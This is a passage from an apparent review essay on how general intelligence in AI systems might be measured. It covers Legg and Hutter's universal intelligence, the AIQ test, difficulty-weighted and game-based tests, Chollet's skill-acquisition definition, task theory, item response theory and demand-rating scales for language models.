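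*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Doubt is reasonable here, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe when the evidence is incomplete, and that doesn't make simple tasks more important than complex ones. Someone choosing a system for complicated work has no reason to give simple tasks more weight.

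The weighting has some sensible results. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, has very low universal intelligence because it earns little reward in anything but chess, which has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which action has paid best after each observation. They were less sure about people, who might not score much higher than some learning algorithms because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

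Legg and Hutter also reject criticism based on the "no free lunch" theorems, because those theorems assume that every problem has equal weight, which is not true of universal intelligence.

A more troublesome objection is that a small share of the environments determines the score. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) had already answered a similar objection to their own test. They argued that complex games have substantial weight together because there are many more of them than simple ones. They also thought a general agent should manage most simple tasks, and questioned whether a mathematical genius who can't tie his shoes is generally intelligent. If all the agents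 can do the easy tasks, their ranking will depend on the hard ones anyway.

That last point is right, but the remaining differences may be very small. In the three-task example, an agent that solved all three tasks would score 0.004 more than one that solved only the first two.

### Why nobody can compute it, and why the machine matters

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because there is no general method for calculating K. To show that a program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time without finishing, and no procedure can always tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop and produce the right description. We can find short descriptions, but we usually can't prove that they are the shortest.

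K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. A description may be short in one programming language and long in another. The effect on K itself is limited because any such machine can run another's programs with a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to K.

But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of ten bits changes a task's weight by a factor of 1,024. In the three-task example, the first task might take 8 bits to describe on a different machine and the third might take 2. A would then score about 0.004 and B about 0.281, which reverses the ranking.

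Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, pointed out that with a suitable machine, the simplicity weighting can approximate any computable weighting as closely as we like, so the formula can produce virtually any measure of performance. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective" in this sense, which is the definition's main weakness. Evaluators who use the formula still have to decide which tasks matter, which they do by choosing a machine.

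### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided calculating K by generating environments as random programs. If a computer picks bits by coin toss until it has a complete program, the chance of getting any particular 8-bit program is 1 in 256, and each additional bit halves the chance. Short programs therefore come up more often, so no further weighting is needed. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled programs.

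The programs were written in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, which makes random programs easy to generate. In each cycle, the program received the agent's actions so far and returned a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that some environments would involve chance. They discarded the roughly 10% of programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They ran each program twice, the second time with gains and losses reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

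They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In the longest trials, of 100,000 cycles, the agents came out in the order that Legg and Veness expected:

1. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, which no computer can run
2. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning how much reward each action brings in each situation
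3. An agent that tracked the average reward for each action but ignored its observations
4. The random agent, with a score of zero

MC-AIXI did relatively worse in shorter trials, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. So the ranking depended on trial length as well as on the choice of tasks. When Legg and Veness let MC-AIXI plan more before each action, its score consistently rose.

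The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape, put the observation before the reward, or raised the limit on computing steps. But these were all small changes to one machine, and they acknowledged that researchers would need to try others.

The test ranked a few learning programs as experts would have. This result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence that random programs are a fair sample of what a general system should be able to do. Almost 40% of the environments came from programs of ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found the very shortest programs uninteresting, and once programs reached about 30 symbols, many seemed incomprehensible to them.

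They also mention an experiment by other researchers in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in small, randomly structured environments. They suspected that such patterns suit algorithms better than people. Someone who wants a measure free of human bias could accept this result, but someone who takes people as the model of general intelligence would conclude that the tasks were badly chosen.

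### Weighting by difficulty

A complex environment isn't necessarily a difficult one. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment whose structure takes a long description but which pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They still prefer to weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because an agent that follows Occam's razor compares explanations of its whole environment, including the parts that have no effect on its reward.

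Hernández-Orallo proposes weighting tasks by difficulty instead. He defines a task's difficulty as the complexity of the simplest policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does it acceptably. The evaluator first decides how much each level of difficulty should count and then chooses tasks within each level.

The idea comes from the C-test, an earlier test in which people or programs continue a series of letters. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, for example, continues with g, because it interleaves a series going forwards (a, c, e, g) with one going backwards (a, z, y, x). In a letter series, the program that generates the letters is also the solution, so the task and the solution are equally complex, but this is no longer true once the agent has to act in an environment.

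If every level counts equally, a system that can do everything up to level 20 scores twice as high as one that stops at level 10. In the three-task example, B would score twice as high as A if the tasks were at three different levels. If B's two tasks were equally difficult, they would share one level, and A and B would tie.

Hernández-Orallo also wants the tasks at each level to have varied solutions. Otherwise an evaluator could fill a level with hundreds of tasks that look different but have the same solution, and a system that knew that solution would get full marks. To prevent this, the evaluator can start from many different policies of the right complexity and, for each one, create tasks that it solves.

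*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) suggests a more experimental way to find out how difficult a task is. The evaluator generates many policies, tries them all on the task, and compares how well policies of different complexity perform. The evaluator can then pick tasks at a suitable level for a particular system, which should be more informative than drawing tasks at random, weighted towards simpler ones.

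The main objection is that most of the earlier problems return. The complexity of the simplest policy depends on the reference machine, and there is no general way to calculate it. Somebody also has to decide what counts as acceptable performance and which levels to include. The choice of levels can change the ranking, since one agent may be ahead over levels 1 to 10 and another over levels 1 to 20.

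Hernández-Orallo reasonably replies that changing the reference machine adds a limited number of bits to a policy's complexity, which matters little unless the policy is very simple. A task might move up or down a few difficulty levels, but its weight wouldn't change a thousandfold. He thinks which levels should count depends on whether the evaluator cares more about failures at easy tasks or at hard ones. Plotting an agent's success at each level at least lets readers see both kinds of failure.

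### Choosing games

Schaul and colleagues kept the simplicity weighting but restricted the environments to games. A game's score is a natural measure of success, and in most games a beginner can make some progress while an expert can do much better. Games also require a variety of skills. Battleships, unlike chess, hides part of the board, so players have to guess where the ships are and remember earlier shots.

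Each game would have a description in a special language, and its complexity would be

K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ)

where l(μ) is the length of the description and τ(μ) is the expected time it takes to run the game once. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time adds as much complexity as one more bit of description. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this is something a computer can work out. The test would draw games at random, favouring those with low complexity, and its results would become more accurate the longer it ran.

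Schaul and colleagues also wanted the test to account for the agent's own computing time, which Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence leaves out. Their definition gives two agents that choose the same actions the same score, even if one would need billions of years to choose.

If the scoring rule is badly chosen, an agent can get a high score without performing well. If the score were reward per second, an agent could act at random but very fast, and its many small rewards would add up. If the score were improvement over time, it could play badly on purpose at the start. Schaul and colleagues therefore give each agent a fixed amount of time, which it divides between a learning phase that isn't scored and an evaluation phase that is. The agent decides when to switch and cannot go back.

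One objection to testing agents on randomly generated games is that most of the games would be pointless. Schaul and colleagues reply that every agent will fail at the impossible games and every minimally intelligent agent will learn the trivial ones, so the ranking will depend on the more interesting games.

Schaul and colleagues concede more to the objection that games test only a narrow part of intelligence. How narrow depends on the language used to describe the games. The sample definition of tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition, but six lines in Ludi, a more specialised language for board games. Tic-tac-toe would therefore have a much greater weight in a test that used Ludi, which is a practical case of the reference-machine problem. They suggest holding several competitions, each using a language with a different bias. That would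 show whether an agent's lead depends on the language, though somebody would still have to combine the results to get a single ranking.

### Weighting by the tasks people meet

Another option is to weight tasks by how often people or animals face them. Nilsson's employment test, which the 2009 roadmap group took as its end goal, is a simple version of this. It measures progress by the percentage of human jobs that machines can do.

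McPherson (2021) objects in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* that tests like this are biased towards human-like intelligence, because people choose tasks that they think require intelligence. McPherson also criticises such tests for having only two outcomes, pass or fail, but Nilsson's test gives a percentage.

A percentage of jobs also depends on how we count them. If each occupation counts once, a rare trade has the same weight as nursing. Counting workers, hours or wages would give different results, and all of these percentages would change with the economy.

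In Legg and Veness's test, the choice of reference machine affects how likely each task is to appear. A simple machine makes small abstract puzzles more likely, and a machine designed for handling lists does the same for tasks that involve lists. Legg and Veness suggested that a machine that closely resembled the real world would make each challenge as likely in the test as it is in reality, but they used a simple machine because a realistic one would be far harder to develop.

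François Chollet defends human-centred evaluation on principle in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, comparing intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, so each person could be given a general fitness score. But that score would be general only across things humans can do, since even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus.

Human thinking is specialised too. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple method that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that we can only measure intelligence over a stated range of tasks, and that tasks relevant to people are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully.

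An evaluator who tests only human tasks could overlook a system that is broadly capable at tasks people never do. Chollet accepts this limitation and doesn't deny that such intelligence could exist or be valuable. His argument is a good reason to label the resulting scores as human-centred, but it doesn't determine how much each human task should count.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

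Chollet thinks that even the right tasks can mislead us if we look only at how well a system does them, because developers can raise its skill by building in knowledge of the task, or by giving it so much training data that it has already met almost every situation. In principle, a program could master any video game by storing a huge number of situations, each with a good response, and looking up the closest match. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors (what it knows at the start) and its experience.

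In the formal version, a learning system produces a "skill program" for each task. The system keeps revising this program during training, and the evaluator then tests a frozen copy of it on new situations. If the evaluator only cares whether the program reaches a required level of skill, the system's intelligence is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

- θ is the required level of skill at the task, and ω is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it.
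- C is a curriculum, a sequence of training that gets the system to the required level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum Σ covers all such curricula.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is high when the training and the system's initial knowledge leave much of the solution still to be found.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system's initial knowledge already provides.
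- E stands for experience, the amount of relevant new information that the system receives in training.

Suppose two systems reach the required skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.3, so its fraction is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The other needs experience of 0.9, so its fraction is 0.6/1.0, or 0.6. The first counts as more intelligent on this task even though the two end up equally skilled.

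In one of Chollet's examples of generalisation difficulty, a program learns to label points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that every point above zero is "true". This rule mislabels a new point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

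Chollet's approach is almost the reverse of Legg and Hutter's, which is meant to reward agents for preferring the simplest explanation of what they have seen. In Chollet's formula, a task adds nothing to the score if the simplest program that fits the training data is also good enough for the test.

The main practical objection is that the formula is no easier to calculate than universal intelligence, because GD, P and E all depend on the lengths of shortest programs. Chollet admits that quantifying prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical, so he wants comparisons to start from shared priors, and he designed his ARC benchmark to allow this. Language models make the problem worse, because their training text contains an unknown amount of information relevant to any given task. The formula adds priors and experience together, so the total is the same whichever we call this information,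 but we still have to estimate how much of it there is.

Other critics question the definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we mean by the word. Legg and Hutter had earlier argued against making efficiency part of the definition. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

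But the rat example is about physical resources, whereas Chollet's formula measures how much information a system needs. Agents that learn quickly from little data also do better on universal intelligence, so the two definitions are closer on this point than they first appear. Chollet wants a definition that researchers can use to guide their work. He doesn't claim it is the one true definition, and he says that the values ω are subjective.

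### Dropping intelligence and keeping generality

Ruchira Dhar, Ninell Oldenburg and Anders Søgaard would stop trying to measure intelligence at all. In *On the Measure of a Model*, they identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI. "Generality" is the assumption that a system should do well at many tasks, "stability" that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and "realism" that success comes from a real underlying property called intelligence. They keep only generality, which they define as a model's expected score across tasks:

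G(M) = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the score of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the probability distribution over tasks.

As part of their case, they compared language models' scores on ARC with their standing on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers, and their results in answering questions, extracting information from text and programming. Models that did better on ARC were not reliably better on the other measures. This counts against using ARC to choose a model for everyday work, and Chollet himself says that a good benchmark should predict success at real-world tasks. It is weaker evidence against his definition, because a model can become good at everyday work by training on large amounts of data, and he wants to discount skill gained that way.

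They also offer a thought experiment about three engineers who design robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports and succeeds. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. This shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a single underlying ability, but not that aiming for breadth works better, since the first engineer knew about polo in advance and the third's failure is assumed.

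Dhar and her co-authors argue mathematically that testing a model on n tasks, instead of one, reduces the error in estimating its average performance by a factor of about √n. With 100 tasks, the error would be about a tenth as large. Averages normally behave this way if the evaluator draws the tasks independently from Q. But they also give an error that shrinks with the total number of examples, which would mean that more questions on each task could make up for having few tasks. Their derivation doesn't support this, because an earlier step includes an error that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows.

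People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, which someone might take as proof that intelligence is real. One reply is that different tasks may simply make overlapping demands, so we needn't assume a single capacity behind them. Correlations between scores can't show which explanation is right, but an evaluator who only wants to know how widely a model succeeds doesn't need to decide between them.

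There is also some tension in their proposal, because they criticise averages that ignore difficulty but define generality as such an average. They therefore need a separate statistic for how success changes with difficulty.

The bigger problem is that they don't say how to choose Q. They ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of the evaluation, and they see it as an advantage that the sample can change as people find new uses for models. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a permanent list of tasks. But whether a sample is representative depends on which uses it is meant to represent, so two evaluators with different uses in mind can disagree about which system is more general without either making a mistake. In the three-task example, A is more general than B whenever the first task has more than half the weight.

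## How can tasks be compared and their difficulty measured?

Participants at EGPAI 2016 asked whether there could be a theory of tasks, or of cognitive abilities, that would let evaluators compare systems more directly. So far, researchers have only outlined a theory of tasks, mainly for simple physical ones. Without a complete theory, evaluators can either infer a task's difficulty from which systems succeed at it or rate its demands before any system tries it. "Difficult" means something slightly different in each case, and a ranking of tasks that holds for one group of systems may not hold for another.

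### A theory of tasks

Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues pointed out in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016) that AI has nothing comparable to the knowledge engineers have of their tasks. Engineers designing an airliner to carry 300 people across the Atlantic in eight hours can change the wind speed, runway length or angle of descent in a simulation before anything flies, and they understand how each change affects the aircraft. AI researchers choose tasks case by case and can't say how a board game relates to answering questions.

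Thórisson and colleagues point out that a score depends on the agent, the task and the environment, so evaluators who want to attribute a difference in scores to the agents have to keep the task and environment constant. That seems to require giving every system the same tests. They argue that no set of tests could both suit every AI system and distinguish between every pair of them, and that developers would soon build specialised systems to pass it. They would rather test each system in its "natural habitat" and then work out how the habitats relate. If we knew how a warehouse task compared with a kitchen task on the dimensions that matter, we could compare two robots that had each done only one of them.

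A theory that made this possible would let evaluators:

- compare tasks, whether or not they look alike
- describe a task more abstractly or more concretely
- estimate the time, energy and other resources it takes, and the cost of errors
- measure features that make it complex, such as how much the agent can observe and how late feedback arrives
- split it into subtasks
- build new tasks by combining or varying old ones

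In their sketch, a "world" consists of variables, the values each variable can take, a starting state, rules that turn one state into the next, and any relations between variables that always hold. An agent has a body and a controller, which is roughly its mind. The theory covers the body, because sensors and motors limit what any controller could do, but leaves out the controller so that evaluators don't confuse the task with the learner. A problem is a starting state together with states to reach and states to avoid. It becomes a task when somebody assigns it to an agent, and how they communicate it is part of the task.

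One example is a very simple driving task. An agent with a mass of 2 starts at rest at position 2 on a frictionless surface and has to pass position 10 within five seconds. It has 10 joules of energy and controls only the power, up to 10 joules per second. At full power, the energy runs out after one second, and the agent coasts past the target at 2.863 seconds. At a steady 0.15 joules per second, it would have 8.52 joules left but would take 9.865 seconds and miss the deadline. The same equations show that the agent uses the least energy to arrive on time, about 2.7 joules, if it runs at full power for about a quarter of a second and then coasts.

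All of these figures come from the task description, before anyone has tested an agent, so the evaluator can use them as a fixed baseline. An agent that used 5.4 joules, for example, would have used twice the energy the task requires. The evaluator can also add friction, hills or a sensor delay, or require the agent to stop at the target, and know exactly how each variant differs from the original.

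But the energy a task takes is not the same as its difficulty. Thórisson and colleagues suggest dividing the number of action sequences that solve a task by the number of all possible sequences, which gives the chance that an agent acting at random would succeed. If that chance is 1 in 10 for one task and 1 in 20 for another, it is 1 in 200 for doing both in a row, so evaluators could estimate the difficulty of long tasks from that of short ones. This only works if the way the agent finishes the first task doesn't affect the second.

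A bigger problem is that useful systems don't act at random. Typing out a given sentence is almost impossible for a random agent but trivial for anyone who can read and type. A random agent shows how hard a task is for only one system, and what is hard for it may be easy for every system we care about. In their EGPAI paper, Bieger and colleagues similarly treated the number of dimensions as part of a task's definition, but difficulty as something that emerges only when a particular system attempts the task.

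The same paper defines the distance between two tasks. The evaluator measures several properties of each task, lists the values, and calculates the Euclidean distance between the two lists. This works for any properties, so someone still has to choose them and their units. For example, a difference in duration counts 60 times as much when measured in seconds instead of minutes.

Thórisson and colleagues defend the focus on physics by saying that all worthwhile activities of AI systems eventually result in physical events. That may be true, but the time and energy needed to write down a proof are a very poor measure of how hard the proof was to find.

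They wrote in 2016 that no such theory existed yet and that researchers would have to build it piece by piece. The prototype tool that Thorarensen and colleagues presented at EGPAI was one early piece. In a 2020/21 thesis, Belenchia outlined a theory of tasks based on cause and effect, for analysing tasks and testing whether a system understands them. Talevi (2023) used task theory as part of a broader theory of learning and meaning. These are still outlines, and no known version covers the text-based tasks that evaluators now use to test language models.

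### Inferring difficulty from results

Even in a simple video game, it is hard to work out the difficulty from the game's features. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo doubted that the number of opponents or the size of the game would help much. They used item response theory (IRT) instead, which psychologists developed for exams. The version with two parameters for each task is

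P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability that a system succeeds at the task.
- θ is the system's ability.
- b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When the two are equal, the system has a 50% chance.
- a is the task's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the task's difficulty.

Suppose a system has an ability of 1 and each task has a discrimination of 1. The system's chance of success is 73% on a task of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 2. If the discrimination were 3, the chances would be 95%, 50% and 5%. A task with high discrimination is therefore very useful for distinguishing between systems whose ability is close to its difficulty. If the discrimination is negative, better systems are more likely to fail.

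The evaluator has to estimate each system's ability and each task's difficulty and discrimination from a table of successes and failures. The usual procedure starts with rough estimates of ability, such as the number of tasks each system solved. It finds the difficulties and discriminations that best fit those abilities, uses them to improve the ability estimates, and repeats until the model fits well enough.

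Difficulty and discrimination describe the task, while ability describes the system. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo added a fourth indicator, generality, as the system's counterpart to discrimination. A task discriminates well if able systems solve it and weak ones don't. Similarly, a system is general if it solves easy tasks and fails at hard ones, with few exceptions either way. Their formula is

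γ = 1 / Σ σ²(h)

where σ²(h) is the variance of the system's results on tasks at difficulty level h, and the sum covers all levels. The less a system's results vary among equally difficult tasks, the higher its generality.

Imagine six tasks of rising difficulty. Agent A solves the three easiest, and agent B solves the first, fourth and sixth. Both have an average of 0.5. If we group the tasks into three levels of two, their generality is very different:

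| Level | Tasks | A's results | A's variance | B's results | B's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 3, 4 | 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| Hard | 5, 6 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| **Sum of variances** | | | 0.25 | | 0.75 |
| **Generality** | | | 4 | | 1.33 |

A is three times as general as B, but the figures depend on how the tasks are grouped into levels. With two levels of three tasks each, A has no variance within either level, so its generality is infinite, while B's is 2.25. With a single level, both have a generality of 4. With six levels of one task each, both have infinite generality because a single task can't vary within its level. Evaluators therefore need several tasks at each level, and Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo set a minimum of ten.

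An agent that fails every task also has infinite generality by this formula. So does an agent that fails all the easy tasks and solves all the hard ones, because the formula only involves variation within each difficulty level. Plotting success against difficulty would reveal such a case. The two researchers drew these plots and used the steepness of the curve as a proxy for generality.

### What the four indicators showed

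Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied the indicators to two collections of video games. For 49 Atari 2600 games, they gathered published results for about 40 learning techniques and counted a success when a technique at least matched the human score. They also used data from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, in which 23 programs played five levels of each of 49 games, five times per level, for a total of 28,175 attempts. They counted a program as successful at a level if it won at least as often as it lost.

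As the model assumes, discrimination was positive for 37 of the 41 Atari games that could be analysed and for 148 of the 154 competition tasks. *Tennis* had the highest estimated difficulty of the Atari games but slightly negative discrimination, so the weaker techniques did a little better on it. This may be because a player has to do something fairly elaborate before earning any points, but can avoid heavy losses by never serving.

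Removing a task with negative discrimination makes sense if its scoring is faulty. But a task can also have negative discrimination because it is the only one of its kind in the benchmark and the supposedly able systems are narrower than they look. In that case the benchmark needs more tasks like it, and removing it would make the systems appear more general than they are.

Techniques with higher ability were not noticeably more or less general. The correlation between the two was −0.16 for the Atari games and −0.03 for the competition. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found this reassuring because it suggests that progress on these benchmarks had not made techniques less general. But the evidence is fairly weak. Many of the Atari techniques were variants of the same deep-learning method. The researchers also had to drop seven Atari games on which every technique fell short of the human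 score, because the model cannot estimate difficulty when all the results are the same. A lack of generality might have been easiest to see in those games.

All four indicators depend on which systems and tasks are in the table. A pocket calculator can easily multiply two eight-digit numbers but can't explain a joke, while most people find explaining a joke easier than the multiplication. IRT gives each task only one difficulty, so if we put people and calculators in the same table, the estimate would be a compromise that described neither group well. The tasks would also seem to discriminate badly, although each might discriminate very well within one group.

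A system's ability score can change when other systems join the table, even if the system itself hasn't changed. This also happens with the Epoch Capability Index, which gives each AI model a single capability score. Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab note in *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* that adding a new model or benchmark changes all the index's scores.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping the estimated difficulties fixed and scoring new systems against them. Scores then stay comparable from one year's competition to the next, although the scale still reflects what was hard for the older systems. Evaluators can also include some systems whose relative ability is known in advance. For example, researchers have used the number of trees in a random forest, a program that makes predictions by combining many decision trees, to gauge its ability.

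Neither remedy helps with a task that nobody has tried, because IRT estimates a task's difficulty from results on that task. This is a serious limitation when the aim is to predict how a general-purpose system will do on new tasks.

### Rating what a task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), including Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, tried to avoid both problems by rating the tasks themselves. A revised version appeared in *Nature* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), and in its supplement the team explains why they wanted scales that don't depend on a population of models. Two earlier studies had looked for the underlying abilities that explain language models' scores. One found three and the other, a few months later, found a single general one, most likely because they had sampled different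 models, which are a much less stable population than adult humans.

The method has 18 scales, each running from 0 (not required for the task at all) to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. A false-belief test, like the roadmap group's example of Sam and the ball, might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

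The remaining two scales measure what makes a question harder without requiring more of any ability. "Atypicality" is how unlikely it is that the question, or something like it, has appeared before, which matters because of contamination. "Volume" reflects how long a competent person would need. A question with ten simple additions takes no more skill at arithmetic than one addition, but a system that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A separate figure, "unguessability", is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

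Rating thousands of questions by hand would be very expensive, so Zhou and colleagues gave detailed written criteria to a language model, GPT-4o. It produced 289,944 ratings of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and then settled on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with these averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. In the 2026 version, another large model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 0.83, and a much smaller Llama model reached 0.74. The ratings therefore don't depend heavily on which model is used, as long as it is good enough.

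To measure a system's ability on one scale, the researchers use only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one that scale measures. They plot the success rate at each level and fit a curve similar to the one in IRT. The system's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If an evaluator included each level 5 question hundreds of times, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level and the ability score of 4.3 would stay the same.

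A system's abilities are calculated from its own results alone, so testing other systems doesn't affect them. They can also help to explain its failures. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we should expect it to fail because its second ability is too low, even though the others are more than enough.

### How well the ratings predict success

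Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models, from Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a given question correctly. They then checked the program's predictions on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training, and on whole benchmarks left out of the training.

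Their main measure is the probability that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program rates success as more likely on the first. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the better ones:

| What the program uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
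| The question's text, through a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The question's text, through averaged word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Everything except those three | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The ratings predicted success as well as the fine-tuned model did on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. Their probabilities were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Once the ratings existed, training took about four seconds per language model on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned model needed 300 hours on a graphics processor.

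This is the best evidence so far that evaluators can compare very different tasks on common scales and learn something useful about a task no system has tried. It is weaker evidence that the scales correspond to 18 separate abilities. With only six of the 19 ratings, the figures were still 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74. Asking GPT-4o to rate a question's difficulty from 1 to 5 gave 0.70 on new benchmarks, slightly better than the fine-tuned model and only 0.05 below the full set. The extra scales are more useful for explaining a model's failures than for predicting them.

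Models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer did better at logic and mathematics, and also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. However, only about 300 questions tested the ability to model other minds.

Other researchers have started to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025), for instance, uses them to choose smaller sets of test questions. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues removed questions whose demands closely resembled those of others. The remaining 6,179 questions gave nearly the same ability profiles as all 16,108.

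### Do the ratings hold for other systems?

A task's ratings are the same for every system, but how well each rating predicts performance can vary between systems. The level of logical reasoning was the second most useful predictor for the Llama models, but it wasn't among the ten most useful for a group of small reasoning models from DeepSeek. Zhou and colleagues therefore train a separate program for each system, which first requires thousands of results from that system.

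Predictions also worsened most for models that reason before they answer, which have since become standard. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, the figure fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, a reasoning model, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because too few questions are hard enough to make the best models fail.

That shortage also affects the ability scores. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* looked at 21 models, and at least one had passed level 5 in every group of scales, but the battery contains no questions rated above 5. To fit a curve to a model's results, Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume success is zero, and give it half the total weight. This hardly matters for a weak model, whose success rate has already dropped by level 4 or 5, but if a model still answers most level 5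 questions correctly, the position of its curve depends heavily on the assumption. A score of 7 is therefore much less trustworthy than a score of 3. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of criteria that would divide the questions now at "5 or above" into levels from 5 to 10.

Scores can also be misleading when a system's abilities are very uneven. Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab give the example of a question that demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science, and a system with abilities of 6 and 1. The system will probably fail because it doesn't know the science. But mathematics is the higher demand, so the failure lowers its mathematics score and doesn't count towards its science score. The researchers still expect the broad trends to hold under a better method.

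The scales depend on a human population rather than a population of AI models. Zhou and colleagues define each level by how many people would have to be sampled to find one who can do the task. At level 3, a sample of 1,000 people should have a better than 95% chance of including at least one who succeeds, which means that roughly 3 in 1,000 people can do the task. This is hard to reconcile with the criteria for knowledge, where level 3 is what people typically learn at high school, which seems a much lower standard.

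In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero and colleagues try to justify the levels better by basing them on human success rates. They take questions with known success rates, use language models to adjust for the difference between the people who took each test and the world's population, and convert the resulting estimates into levels. The Policy Lab's researchers considered estimates for the whole world's population too unreliable for now, so they used 183 questions from an international test of 13- and 14-year-olds. They found that by mid-2024 language models had surpassed good students of that age on every group of scales they could compare.

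Better human data would make the levels more meaningful, but the levels would still describe what is hard for people. The current scales also cover only text, so evaluators would need new ones for robots or for systems that see and hear. Even for language models, a task's difficulty for people is an uneven guide to its difficulty for the model. Zhou and colleagues note that models may solve extremely challenging university mathematics yet struggle with some basic arithmetic. Models' success fell steeply as the demand for attention rose, but much more gradually as the demand for knowledge of the social sciences rose. When success falls that gradually, a model still gets an ability score, but the score poorly predicts which questions it will answer correctly.

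## Have shared benchmarks given a common measure?

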